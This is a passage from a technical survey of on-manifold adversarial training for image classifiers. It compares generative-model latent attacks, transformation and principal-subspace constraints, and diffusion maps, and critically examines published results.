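where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the samples in their independent directions. If three directions have variances 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is $36/18=2$. If all three variances are equal, it is 3. The ratio roughly counts the directions in which the samples spread out substantially.

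The class regions of a standard CIFAR-10 network had a dimension of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 250 for the most robust of the 18 networks and about 10 for natural images of a single class. A second method, based on distances between nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the standard network, about 150 for the most robust and a little over 20 for natural images. Across the 18 networks, higher robust accuracy correlated with lower dimension, although none of them had been trained to lower it. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions for deer, dogs and horses had participation ratios between 80 and 140, and some of their samples looked recognisably like those animals. Samples from most other regions looked like noise.

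The figures for robust networks may be somewhat too low compared with those for standard networks. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, while standard networks often exceed 95%, so a threshold of 0.9 picks out a more extreme part of the robust networks' class regions. Even so, the fall from about 3,060 to 250 is large and supports the view that robust training acts mostly off the manifold.

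It does not show that this is what lowers clean accuracy. The remaining gap between 250 and 10 suggests a test, because much of the off-manifold space is still not under control. If the noise explanation is right, closing the gap would require still more data or lower accuracy further, whereas if the insensitivity explanation is right, it would do neither.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

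The most obvious experiment, training on on-manifold examples alone and checking clean accuracy, does little to separate the explanations. If the examples keep their true labels, all three allow clean accuracy to stay high, because the classifier no longer has to resist pixel-space attacks. Other experiments are more informative:

| Experiment | Noise | Fragile features | Insensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
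| Ordinary adversarial training with far more data | The accuracy gap closes | A gap remains | A gap remains if the norm ball reaches far enough along the manifold |
| Training on normal perturbations only | Accuracy falls, then recovers with more data | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |
| Adding on-manifold examples to ordinary adversarial training, at equal robust accuracy | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises only up to a ceiling set by the data | Accuracy rises only if the classifier regains its response along the manifold |

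More training data closed the clean-accuracy gap on FONTS, but on CIFAR-10 the gap remained even with the full training set. Only Zhang and colleagues have tested normal perturbations, and only in a toy experiment. The comparison at equal robust accuracy matters most to anyone who wants to use the method, because combined training keeps the norm-ball examples. Even if the noise explanation is right, on-manifold examples can only compensate for the noise, because the classifier still has to learn it.

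All of these tests also depend on the model of the manifold. A generative model with a short latent code tends to leave out the directions in which images vary least, and those directions may carry fragile features. An experimenter would then count a perturbation that erases information about the label as off-manifold, and the resulting loss of accuracy would look like evidence for the noise explanation. Repeating the tests with longer codes would help to distinguish lost information from noise. If training on off-manifold perturbations does less harm to clean accuracy as the code gets longer, some of what looked like noise was information about the label.

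## Constraining perturbations with a generative model

In on-manifold adversarial training, researchers train a generative model, find the latent code of each training image, and search near that code for an image that the classifier gets wrong. How they do this determines whether the resulting images look real and still match their labels.

### Training the model

A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder maps an image to a narrow distribution over codes, with a mean and a variance for each entry, and the decoder turns a code drawn from that distribution back into an image. Training favors accurate reconstructions and keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian, so that random draws from the Gaussian also decode to plausible images. The decoded images tend to be blurry. A generative adversarial network (GAN) usually produces sharper ones. A plain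 GAN has no encoder, but its generator turns codes into images as a VAE's decoder does. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that are harder to tell apart from real ones.

Stutz and colleagues combined the two in a VAE-GAN. Its encoder minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\|x-\mathrm{dec}(z)\|_1\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

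where $q(z\mid x)$ is the cloud of codes for image $x$, $p(z)$ is the standard Gaussian, and $\lambda$ now weights the reconstruction error. The decoder minimises the same reconstruction error plus $-\log \mathrm{dis}(\mathrm{dec}(z))$, where $\mathrm{dis}$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to an image being real. This last term penalises blur, because blurred images are easy to tell from real ones. The codes have ten entries.

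One model per class is the safest way to preserve labels, and Stutz and colleagues have direct evidence for it. They also trained a single VAE-GAN on all classes, which puts every class in one latent space without clear boundaries. Even after they cut the latent radius from 0.3 to 0.1, some perturbed codes decoded to a different character, and training on these examples gave slightly lower accuracy than normal training. But with separate models, a data set with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 of them, each trained on only a small part of the data.

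Xiao and colleagues used a conditional VAE, a single model that receives the label as an extra input. The attack changes the latent code but not the label, which should keep the image in its class, although the decoder isn't guaranteed to produce an image that matches the label for every code. The code has 10 dimensions for MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10.

For larger photographs, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, trained a single StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic images, on ten ImageNet classes. The search for perturbations does not use labels as input, so the only safeguard against changing an image's class is to keep the search within a small radius in latent space.

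StyleGAN also offers a choice of latent space. A mapping network turns a Gaussian vector $z$ into a style code $w$, and a synthesis network $g$ turns $w$ into an image. Lin and colleagues perturb $w$ because $g$ is less curved than the full generator and easier to invert. The lower curvature should make a step of a given size affect different images more similarly. But the mapping network may reach only part of the space of style codes, so a search over $w$ can enter regions where $g$ was not trained.

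### Finding the latent code

A VAE's encoder finds a code in a single pass, but the code is only approximate. For a GAN, one usually has to search. Lin and colleagues solve a separate problem for each photograph $x_i$:

$$w_i=\arg\min_w\;\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(g(w),x_i\big)+\|g(w)-x_i\|_1.$$

The search generates an image $g(w)$ from a trial code $w$, measures how far the image is from the photograph, and follows the gradient to a better code while the weights of $g$ stay fixed. The $\ell_1$ term adds up the absolute differences between colour values. If three values in the photograph are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and the generated ones are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the term equals $0.1+0+0.2=0.3$. Minimising it keeps colours and positions roughly right, but it heavily penalises a one-pixel shift of a striped pattern, which a person would barely notice. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) passes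 both images through a trained network and compares the internal activations, which matches human judgements of similarity better than the $\ell_1$ term does.

This search is much slower than an encoder, but it runs only once per image. The codes do not depend on the classifier, so they can be stored before training begins.

*Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (Lau, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids reconstruction error altogether by using Glow, a normalising flow that builds its generator $G$ from invertible functions. The code for an image $x$ is $z=G^{-1}(x)$, and decoding it returns exactly the original image.

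An invertible flow cannot reduce the dimension of its input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so its code also has 3,072 entries, and every possible image has a code, including pure static. Requiring a perturbed image to be an output of the flow therefore excludes nothing. The only constraint is the latent radius, which limits the distance between $G^{-1}(\tilde{x})$ and $G^{-1}(x)$. This amounts to a norm ball in the flow's latent coordinates. It may still favour realistic changes, since the flow learned those coordinates from real images, but calling the result "on-manifold" is an overstatement.

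### Searching near the code

The attack then approximates the inner maximisation of on-manifold adversarial training: within the latent radius, it looks for the perturbation $\zeta$ that gives the decoded image $\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)$ the highest loss. With StyleGAN, $w$ takes the place of $z$ and $g$ the place of $\mathrm{dec}$. PGD works here much as it does on pixels, and one step is

$$\zeta^{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\eta,\eta]}\Big(\zeta^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\zeta L(f_\theta(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta^t)),y)\big)\Big).$$

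To compute the gradient, the algorithm decodes the current code and runs the classifier on the resulting image. Backpropagation through the classifier gives the gradient $v$ of the loss with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation through the decoder then turns $v$ into $J^\top v$, where the matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each pixel changes with each entry of the code.

Take a toy decoder with two code entries and three pixels:

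$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\-0.1\\0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^\top v=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both entries of $J^\top v$ are positive, so both entries of $\zeta$ increase by the step size. Lau and colleagues use a step size of $\alpha=0.005$ and a bound of $\eta=0.02$. If $\zeta$ is $(0.018,-0.004)$, the step takes it to $(0.023,0.001)$, and clipping then reduces it to $(0.02,0.001)$. The three pixels rise by about 0.004, 0.002 and 0.0025.

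An ordinary pixel attack would have lowered the second pixel, because the gradient for that pixel is negative. The latent attack can only combine changes that the decoder can make, and this decoder cannot brighten the first pixel without brightening the second, so the attack raises the second pixel too.

After the last step, the decoded image joins the training batch with its original label. The classifier changes as it trains, so the attack has to start again for every batch. Each step requires a pass through the decoder as well as the classifier. Lin and colleagues take five steps. Stutz and colleagues take 40 with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and keep every entry of the perturbed code between −2 and 2, where most of a standard Gaussian lies.

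Some earlier methods perturbed the pixels first and then projected the result onto the manifold. On FONTS, projection would usually have undone the attack because it almost always led back to the original image. Searching over the code avoids this, although Stutz and colleagues still found on-manifold adversarial examples much harder to obtain than ordinary ones.

### Choosing the latent radius

Published values of $\eta$ differ by a factor of 50:

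| Images | Generative model | Latent radius $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Conditional VAE | 1 |
| EMNIST | One VAE-GAN per class | 0.3 |
| EMNIST | One VAE-GAN for all classes | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Conditional VAE | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Glow | 0.02 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | StyleGAN style codes | 0.02 |

The VAE-GANs are those of Stutz and colleagues, the conditional VAEs those of Xiao and colleagues, and the last two rows come from Lau and from Lin. (In one ablation, Lau and colleagues give the latent radius as 0.002, which may be a misprint.)

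These numbers cannot be compared, because a latent space has no natural unit. If someone multiplies every code by ten and has the decoder divide by ten first, the model produces exactly the same images, but a radius of 0.3 becomes a radius of 3.

The number of entries matters too. If the limit applies to each entry separately, a perturbation with $\eta=0.3$ and ten entries can have a length of up to $0.3\sqrt{10}\approx0.95$. With $\eta=0.1$ and 128 entries, the maximum is higher despite the smaller radius, at $0.1\sqrt{128}\approx1.13$.

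Xiao and colleagues chose $\eta$ based on the quality of the decoded images. On CIFAR-10, their encoder gave each image a very small variance, and even slight shifts from the mean code blurred the output, so they used 0.1 instead of the 1 they had used on MNIST. This suggests measuring $\eta$ relative to the encoder's standard deviation. A shift of 0.1 is small if that standard deviation is 1, but if it is 0.01, the shift moves the code far outside the region the decoder was trained on for that image.

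It is better to compare two methods by what their attacks do to images, for example by the typical LPIPS distance between $\mathrm{dec}(z)$ and $\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)$. Someone setting up a new model can raise $\eta$ until labels start to change or artefacts appear, and then reduce it somewhat. If $\eta$ is far too small, the method becomes little more than standard training on reconstructions.

### Failures and how to detect them

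The difference between a training example and the original image has two parts:

$$\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)-x=\big[\mathrm{dec}(z)-x\big]+\big[\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)-\mathrm{dec}(z)\big].$$

The first part is reconstruction error, which remains even when $\zeta=0$, and only the second part comes from the attack. A simple check is to decode the unperturbed codes and compare a standard classifier's accuracy on the reconstructions with its accuracy on the originals.

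Xiao and colleagues' analysis of a linear generative model shows which details disappear first. If the data have variance $\lambda$ in some direction that the code covers, the reconstructions have variance

$$\lambda'=\frac{(\lambda-\sigma^2)^2}{\lambda},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the directions that the code leaves out. With $\sigma^2=0.1$, a wide direction with $\lambda=10$ keeps 98% of its variance, while a thin one with $\lambda=0.2$ keeps only 25%. The directions outside the code lose all of theirs. A classifier trained only on reconstructions will therefore have trouble learning any fragile features that lie in thin directions. Stutz and colleagues reduce this risk by making half of each training batch unaltered images.

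Lau and colleagues tried to measure how much reconstruction error reduces accuracy by replacing their flow with a GAN on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 82.75% to 76.43%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.47% to 43.10%. They attribute the drops to the GAN's inexact reconstructions, which is plausible, but the swap also changed the meaning of the latent radius, so some of the loss could come from perturbations that were too strong or too weak for the new model.

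Changed labels are harder to detect automatically. A second classifier can flag suspicious examples, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. It is safer to have people label a random sample of the decoded images without seeing the originals. If their labels often differ from the training labels, the radius is too large or the generative model needs more information about the class.

A small change to the latent code can also produce a large change in pixels. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the large Lipschitz constants of generative models. A decoder's Lipschitz constant is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a distance. If a CIFAR-10 decoder stretches a latent perturbation of length 1.13 by a factor of five, for example, the pixels change by about 5.7 in $\ell_2$ length, more than three times the longest perturbation that the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows.

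That need not be a fault, because moving a frog slightly to the left changes many pixels and leaves it a frog. It does mean that latent and pixel attacks with small-looking limits may differ greatly in strength. Recording the pixel changes will reveal this, and some methods limit them directly:

- *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) perturbs the latent code of a pretrained diffusion model's autoencoder and adds a soft penalty for large pixel changes after decoding. It is an attack and does not train a classifier.
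- *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) does train classifiers, on data in which some classes have far fewer images than others. It keeps the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit on pixels and biases the search towards regions that the data support.

Finally, a generative model can produce images that are off the manifold and miss some that are on it. Stutz and colleagues found malformed letters among their FONTS examples, and most of their on-manifold examples for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, were not very realistic. Their nearest-neighbour estimate of an image's distance from the manifold can measure the problem. If generated examples tend to lie farther away than real test images, the model is producing things the data do not contain.

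Features from a trained network can help measure realism, for which pixel distance is a crude measure. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) used a pretrained network's features to compare real faces with generated ones. Examples from an earlier GAN method by Song and others were more separate from the real faces, and training on them lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on three data sets. The paper's own examples mixed with the real faces, and training on them raised clean accuracy.

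Neither test detects real images that the model cannot produce, because the images it does produce may all look fine. Finding them requires encoding held-out photographs and inspecting the worst reconstructions, preferably class by class. If the decoder always replaces an unusual pose or background with a common one, the unusual one will never appear in an on-manifold training example.

### On-Manifold ImageNet

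A disappointing training result is hard to interpret when the generative model has so many possible faults. Lin and colleagues addressed this by building On-Manifold ImageNet, a data set whose images all lie exactly on a known manifold.

They started from Mixed-10, which groups ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes, and selected by hand 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs, balanced across the classes. They trained StyleGAN on the training photographs and used the LPIPS and $\ell_1$ search to find a style code for every photograph in both sets. Each entry in the data set contains the style code $w_i$, the reconstruction $g(w_i)$, the original photograph $x_i$ and its label $y_i$.

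In the main experiments, the reconstructions replace the photographs in both training and testing. The generator made every image from a stored code, so the code is exact and reconstruction error is zero. The manifold is the set of all images that $g$ can produce. This allows a fair test of what on-manifold adversarial training can do with a perfect model of the manifold.

The reconstructions are less realistic than the original photographs. A ResNet-50 with standard training on the reconstructions reached 74.72% accuracy on the test reconstructions but 67.21% on the original test photographs. StyleGAN had evidently changed or removed details that matter for classification. "Standard accuracy" on this data set therefore usually means accuracy on generated images, not clean accuracy in the ordinary sense. Lin and colleagues also report results on the original photographs, which are the better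 guide to practical use.

Knowing the manifold exactly does not guarantee correct labels either. Each reconstruction inherits the label of its photograph, even if the generator has distorted the object. Nobody knows where the boundaries between classes lie in the space of style codes, and whether a perturbed image keeps its true label still depends on the choice of $\eta$.

### Diffusion models as the constraint

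Better generative models should reduce many of these problems, and diffusion models are the obvious candidates. *AdvDiffuser* (2023) argues that perturbing the latent codes of GANs and VAEs loses high-level information and produces unnatural images. *NatADiff* (2025) adds that GANs are sensitive to changes in their sampling path, whereas a diffusion model pulls a sample back towards natural images as it removes noise.

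In a common deterministic version called DDIM, each denoising step is

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\epsilon_t.$$

Here $\hat\epsilon_t$ is the network's estimate of the noise in $z_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the signal remains at step $t$. The fraction is an estimate of the clean image, and the rest of the formula mixes a smaller amount of noise back in. Only the initial noise $z_T$ is random, so it determines the image (together with the text prompt, if there is one) and can serve as its latent code.

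The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes the usual attack on a real photograph. The attacker runs DDIM backwards to find a noisy code for the photograph, backpropagates the classifier's loss through the denoising steps, and updates the code. One method in the survey applies manifold-constrained PGD to the latent codes of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. The procedure is nearly the same as with a VAE or GAN, but the survey describes it as a way to attack classifiers, and training with it is much less common.

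The clearest training example comes from Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*. Their detectors are classifiers that distinguish real photographs from AI-generated images. They gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "photo of a [label]" for each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, and adjusted the initial noise for up to 100 steps until the detector classified the generated image as real. They kept six of these images per prompt and fine-tuned the detectors on all 6,000, labelled as fake. The detectors became better at recognising images from other generators.

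This task avoids two of the main difficulties. Every image Stable Diffusion generates is fake, so no perturbation can change the true label, and Zhou and colleagues need no explicit latent radius. (The $\eta$ in their paper is a learning rate, not a radius.) They also start from random noise, so they have no photograph to invert and no reconstruction error. Object classification has neither advantage. For instance, enough change to the noise could turn a frog into something else. Zhou and colleagues also made the adversarial images only once, against already trained detectors, whereas full adversarial training makes new ones as the classifier changes.

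Zhou and colleagues call their examples on-manifold because the generator can produce them, and they checked by eye that the images looked coherent. Other work suggests that whether such examples are on-manifold needs checking every time. *DiffMI* (2025), a study of attacks on face recognition, reports that PGD-style steps can push the initial noise away from the kind the model learned to handle. Denoising then amplifies the error into halos, patchy textures and double contours. In *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues likewise warn that attacks on the initial code alone can drift off the data manifold, and they use intermediate denoising states instead.

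Computation is another obstacle. With 50 denoising steps and ten attack steps, each training example needs 500 forward and backward passes through the denoising network, or 25 million per epoch for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The gradients may also be poor. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) optimised the initial noise to fool an ImageNet classifier and found that full backpropagation through sampling did not carry the classifier's signal back to the noise well. Its proposed shortcut for the gradient could make diffusion-based training more practical.

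For now, diffusion models mostly help robust classifiers without constraining the adversarial perturbations. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), for example, uses them to generate extra training images and aligns the classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model. This improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

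## Constraining perturbations with known transformations, subspaces and diffusion maps

An attack that searches a generative model's latent codes inherits the model's faults, such as blurred details and missing kinds of image. Researchers have also kept perturbations near the data manifold without a generative network. They have limited the attack to label-preserving transformations such as rotation, to the directions in which a class of images varies most, or to a map of the manifold computed directly from the training images.

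### Known transformations

People already know some of the ways in which images vary. A letter A is still an A when it is slightly larger, tilted or further to the left. Stutz and colleagues build this knowledge into the attack, in a method they call adversarial transformation training:

$$\min_\theta\sum_n\;\max_{t\in\mathbb{R}^6,\;\|t\|_\infty\le\eta}L\big(f_\theta(T(x_n;t)),\,y_n\big).$$

Here $T(x;t)$ is the image $x$ after a transformation with six parameters: two for translation, two for shear, one for scale and one for rotation. The image is unchanged when the scale is 1 and the other five parameters are zero, so the limit $\eta$ makes sense only if $t$ contains the scale minus 1 rather than the scale itself. The objective is the same as in on-manifold adversarial training, except that $T$ replaces the encoder and decoder.

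The search needs the gradient of the loss with respect to $t$, so the transformation has to be differentiable. Stutz and colleagues use a spatial transformer, which works out, for each pixel of the new image, where in the old image to read its value. Without shear, the new pixel at position $(u,v)$ reads from

$$\begin{pmatrix}s\cos r&-s\sin r&t_1\\ s\sin r&s\cos r&t_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

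where $s$ is the scale, $r$ the rotation in radians, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ the translation. Positions usually run from −1 to 1 across the image. With $s=1$, $r=0.3$, $t_1=0.1$ and $t_2=0$, the new pixel at $(0.5,\,0)$ reads from about $(0.58,\,0.15)$. That point normally falls between pixels, so the transformer takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones. The weights change continuously with the parameters, and backpropagation can therefore pass the gradient from the pixels back to $t$.

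The limit $\eta$ is meant to keep the transformed image similar to the original and its label correct, but a single value can constrain the six parameters unevenly. In FONTS, the scale ranges from 0.75 to 1.15 and the rotation from −90° to 90°. If the parameters keep their natural units, $\eta=0.3$ lets the attack cross three quarters of the range of scales but only about a tenth of the range of rotations, since 0.3 radians is 17°. It is safer to give each parameter its own limit, or to rescale them all to the same range first.

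On FONTS, these transformations stay on the true manifold because the program that draws the letters varies them in exactly these six ways. Stutz and colleagues therefore treat transformation training and on-manifold training as equivalent there. This equivalence requires limits on the total transformation as well as on the change. Otherwise, a letter that already leans by 85° could lean by 102° after a further 17°, and FONTS contains no such letter.

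For other data sets, it is only an assumption that the transformed images lie on the manifold. Handwriting naturally varies in slant and size, so small shears and scalings of EMNIST characters probably look like real ones. A large rotation can change the label, since half a turn makes a 6 into a 9. The garments in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, are upright and centred, so a tilted shirt keeps the right label but hardly ever occurs in the test set. Training on tilted shirts is unlikely to teach the classifier anything false, but it uses part of the classifier's capacity on images that rarely appear in the test.

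The constraint also excludes any change that the six parameters do not describe, such as thickening a pen stroke, removing the collar from a pullover or changing the light on a face. A good generative model could make all of these changes. But the constrained method starts from the real image, so the only reconstruction error is slight blurring when the transformer averages pixels. Stutz and colleagues found that training with it improved accuracy on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, including where their generative models gave little benefit.

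The transformations alone could account for part of any such improvement, because adding randomly shifted and rotated copies is a standard way to enlarge a training set. Stutz and colleagues therefore also trained classifiers with random values of $t$. Comparing these with the adversarially trained classifiers shows how much the adversarial search contributes.

### The principal directions of each class

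For photographs, nobody can list all the transformations that preserve a label. Xiao and colleagues let the data choose the directions. For each class $y$, they compute the covariance matrix of the training images and keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions in which images of that class vary most. These eigenvectors, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, form the rows of a matrix $A_y$. The attack may then change an image only by a combination of those rows:

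$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \delta\in\text{the span of the rows of }A_y,\quad \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon.$$

This problem has two constraints at once, but a change of variables removes one of them. Any permitted perturbation has the form $\delta=A_y^\top c$, where the vector $c$ holds one coefficient per direction. Because the rows are orthonormal, $A_yA_y^\top$ is the identity, and so

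$$\|\delta\|_2^2=c^\top A_yA_y^\top c=\|c\|_2^2.$$

The perturbation is exactly as long as its vector of coefficients. The attack can therefore search over $c$ alone:

$$\max_{\|c\|_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+A_y^\top c),\,y\big).$$

For example, in an image with three pixels, the directions $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,\,0.6,\,0.8)$ with coefficients $c=(0.3,\,0.4)$ give the perturbation $(0.3,\,0.24,\,0.32)$. Both $c$ and the perturbation have length 0.5.

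PGD now works almost as usual. The gradient with respect to $c$ is $A_y$ times the pixel gradient, and if $c$ is longer than $\varepsilon$, the attack rescales it to length $\varepsilon$. Xiao and colleagues use the $\ell_2$ norm because it keeps this projection simple. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit on the pixels, the allowed perturbations would form a polytope in the subspace, and each projection onto it would require solving a separate optimisation problem.

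A flat subspace is a crude model of a curved manifold. Suppose a white dot slides along a row of 32 black pixels. The dot has one degree of freedom, but the smallest subspace that contains all 32 pictures has 32 dimensions and also contains pictures with several grey dots. The same happens with photographs on a larger scale. Xiao and colleagues keep at least 500 directions on CIFAR-10, whereas Pope and colleagues estimated the manifold's dimension at 13 to 26. Even if the true figure is several times higher, most of a 500-dimensional subspace is off the manifold, so "high-variance" describes these perturbations better than "on-manifold".

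Xiao and colleagues attacked a Wide-ResNet-28, a broad 28-layer network, with standard training and a clean accuracy of 92.14%:

| Directions open to the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The 500 with the most variance | 12% |
| The 500 with the least variance | 22% |
| All 3,072 | 5.27% |

They conclude that on-manifold attacks are more powerful. The difference is real but modest, and more strikingly, the network fails badly in both subspaces, though each has only a sixth of the dimensions. An attack restricted to 500 randomly chosen directions would have been a useful control to show whether the high-variance directions are unusually dangerous or the low-variance ones unusually safe. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, also attribute vulnerability to both on-manifold and off-manifold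 causes, as the title indicates.

The preprint's figures for the adversarially trained network are inconsistent. Xiao and colleagues give it a clean accuracy of 95.71%, higher than the standard network's, but on CIFAR-100 they report the usual drop, from 80.34% to 67.18%. They also report accuracies of 58.74% against attacks on the bottom 1,000 directions and 66.43% against attacks on the top 1,000. That would make the high-variance attack weaker, the opposite of what they conclude. Someone may have swapped the labels in both places.

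Swapping labels does not fix every problem, though, because the same network keeps 73.22% accuracy under a PGD attack on all directions. At an equal size limit, an attack confined to some directions should not do more damage than one that can use all of them, so either the limits differed or one of the figures is wrong. The experiment is poor evidence that adversarial training leaves a special weakness along the manifold. The version that Xiao and colleagues published in *Pattern Recognition* in 2025 is the better source for these numbers, provided they agree with the plotted curves.

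### Training inside a subspace

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on perturbations from these subspaces. Increasing the number of directions from zero to all 3,072 moves the method from standard training to ordinary $\ell_2$ adversarial training.

On CIFAR-10, limiting perturbations to the top 100 directions gave the best clean accuracy, 96.17%. This is 4 points above the 92.14% stated for standard training, but that baseline is doubtful. If the two clean accuracies in the main text are swapped, the gain is about half a point. The smaller gain is more plausible, because standard training usually brings networks of this kind to about 96% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, training on the top 100 directions gave the same clean accuracy as standard training.

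Subspace training did not improve robustness against attacks in the full space, and Xiao and colleagues judge it worse than ordinary adversarial training against such attacks. This is unsurprising because an attacker can still use the directions that the training left out.

Xiao and colleagues also tried the low-variance directions, which is roughly the normal-only training that Zhang and colleagues tested on toy data, applied to real photographs. It never beat standard training on clean CIFAR-10 images. To explain the contrast with high-variance directions, they argue that every adversarial example helps by adding variety to the training set but hurts by shifting it away from the test distribution, and that this shift is small for high-variance perturbations and large for low-variance ones. This agrees with the noise explanation of the trade-off, but the insensitivity explanation also predicts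 that the method would not raise clean accuracy.

Whether low-variance training improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 depends on which baseline is used. Perturbations in the bottom 3,000 directions gave 42.89%, against 24.60% for ordinary adversarial training, but in the main text Xiao and colleagues give ordinary adversarial training 43.92%. It is also hard to see why the restriction would produce such a large gain over the lower baseline, since it leaves out only 72 of the 3,072 directions.

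Class subspaces are also poorly suited to CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class. The covariance of 500 images has nonzero variance in at most 499 directions, so the order of the remaining 2,573 is arbitrary. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, enough to rank all 3,072 directions, although the estimates of the smallest variances are likely to be noisy.

Another way to use the principal directions is to constrain the classifier instead of the perturbations. *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* reports that aligning a model's gradients with a chosen set of principal variations made it more robust to gradient-based attacks. But a defence can defeat such attacks merely by making its gradients uninformative, so an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as the Square Attack in AutoAttack, would be a better test.

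### Diffusion maps

A single subspace for each class cannot capture how a manifold's tangent space changes direction from one image to the next. Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*, instead estimate the curved manifold from the training images. They use diffusion maps, a manifold learning method unrelated to diffusion models.

The method starts with a measure of how close two images are. In some regions the training images are crowded and in others sparse, so Mahler and colleagues divide the distance $d(x,x')$ by the local spacing:

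$$\rho(x,x')=\frac{d(x,x')}{\sqrt{d_k(x)\,d_k(x')}},$$

where $d_k(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $k$th nearest training image. Two images that are 4 apart have $\rho=2$ where the $k$th neighbour is typically 2 away, and $\rho=0.5$ where it is 8 away. A function such as $e^{-\rho^2}$ turns this into a weight, here about 0.02 and 0.78. The images in the crowded region count as nearly unconnected, and those in the sparse region as close neighbours.

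Mahler and colleagues form a matrix of the weights between all pairs of training images, normalise each row to sum to one, and compute the leading eigenvectors. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every training image, and the numbers change slowly from neighbour to neighbour, so a few eigenvectors together act as coordinates on the manifold. For points around a circle, the first non-constant eigenvectors are waves such as the sine and cosine of the angle.

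To extend an eigenvector $\phi_\ell$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_\ell$ to a new image $x$, one takes a weighted average over the training images $x_j$. This is the Nyström extension:

$$\phi_\ell(x)=\frac{1}{\lambda_\ell}\sum_j \hat k(x,x_j)\,\phi_\ell(x_j),$$

with normalised weights $\hat k$. Mahler and colleagues use the same idea to pull an image back onto the manifold. They treat each colour value as a function on the manifold, write it as a sum of the first $L$ eigenvectors, and evaluate the sum at $x$:

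$$P(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_i \phi_\ell(x_i)\,x_i\Big)\,\phi_\ell(x).$$

This is the Nyström projection. A point outside the circle gets roughly the sine and cosine of the nearest point on it, so the projection moves it there. A small $L$ smooths away noise in the data, and with $L=20$ Mahler and colleagues recovered a clean circle from scattered points. They find in practice that the projection returns approximately the nearest point on the manifold, but how the extension behaves far from the data is an open question.

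The formula also limits $P(x)$ to blends of training images, with weights that depend on $x$. The blend can pass for an intermediate image if the neighbouring images differ only slightly, but it will look like a double exposure if they differ a lot.

The attack also needs tangent vectors. A simple way to get them is to run a principal component analysis on an image's nearest neighbours, but in noisy regions the result tends to follow the noise. Mahler and colleagues instead use spectral exterior calculus, which builds vector fields from the same eigenvectors and looks for those that vary most smoothly over the whole data set. In their two-dimensional test, the smooth field kept following the circle where the neighbour-based directions lost it. (Yi and colleagues, by contrast, get their tangent vectors from an autoencoder.)

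One round of the attack then runs as follows:

1. Project the current image onto the manifold.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Keep only the component of the gradient that lies in the tangent space.
4. Take a step in that direction.
5. Apply the Nyström projection, because a straight step leaves a curved surface.
6. Classify the result, and start another round from it if the classifier is still right.

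Unlike PGD, the loop has no norm ball or latent radius, so nothing limits the total distance. It relies on the class manifold to preserve the label.

### The vehicle experiment

Mahler and colleagues tested the attack on pictures of seven types of vehicle, rendered in the simulator AirSim. They rendered each vehicle at one-degree intervals of the camera's azimuth (its direction around the vehicle), from 1° to 360°, and of its look-down angle, from 1° to 45°. With the background fixed, only these two angles vary, so the pictures of one vehicle form a two-dimensional manifold in a space of 49,152 colour values.

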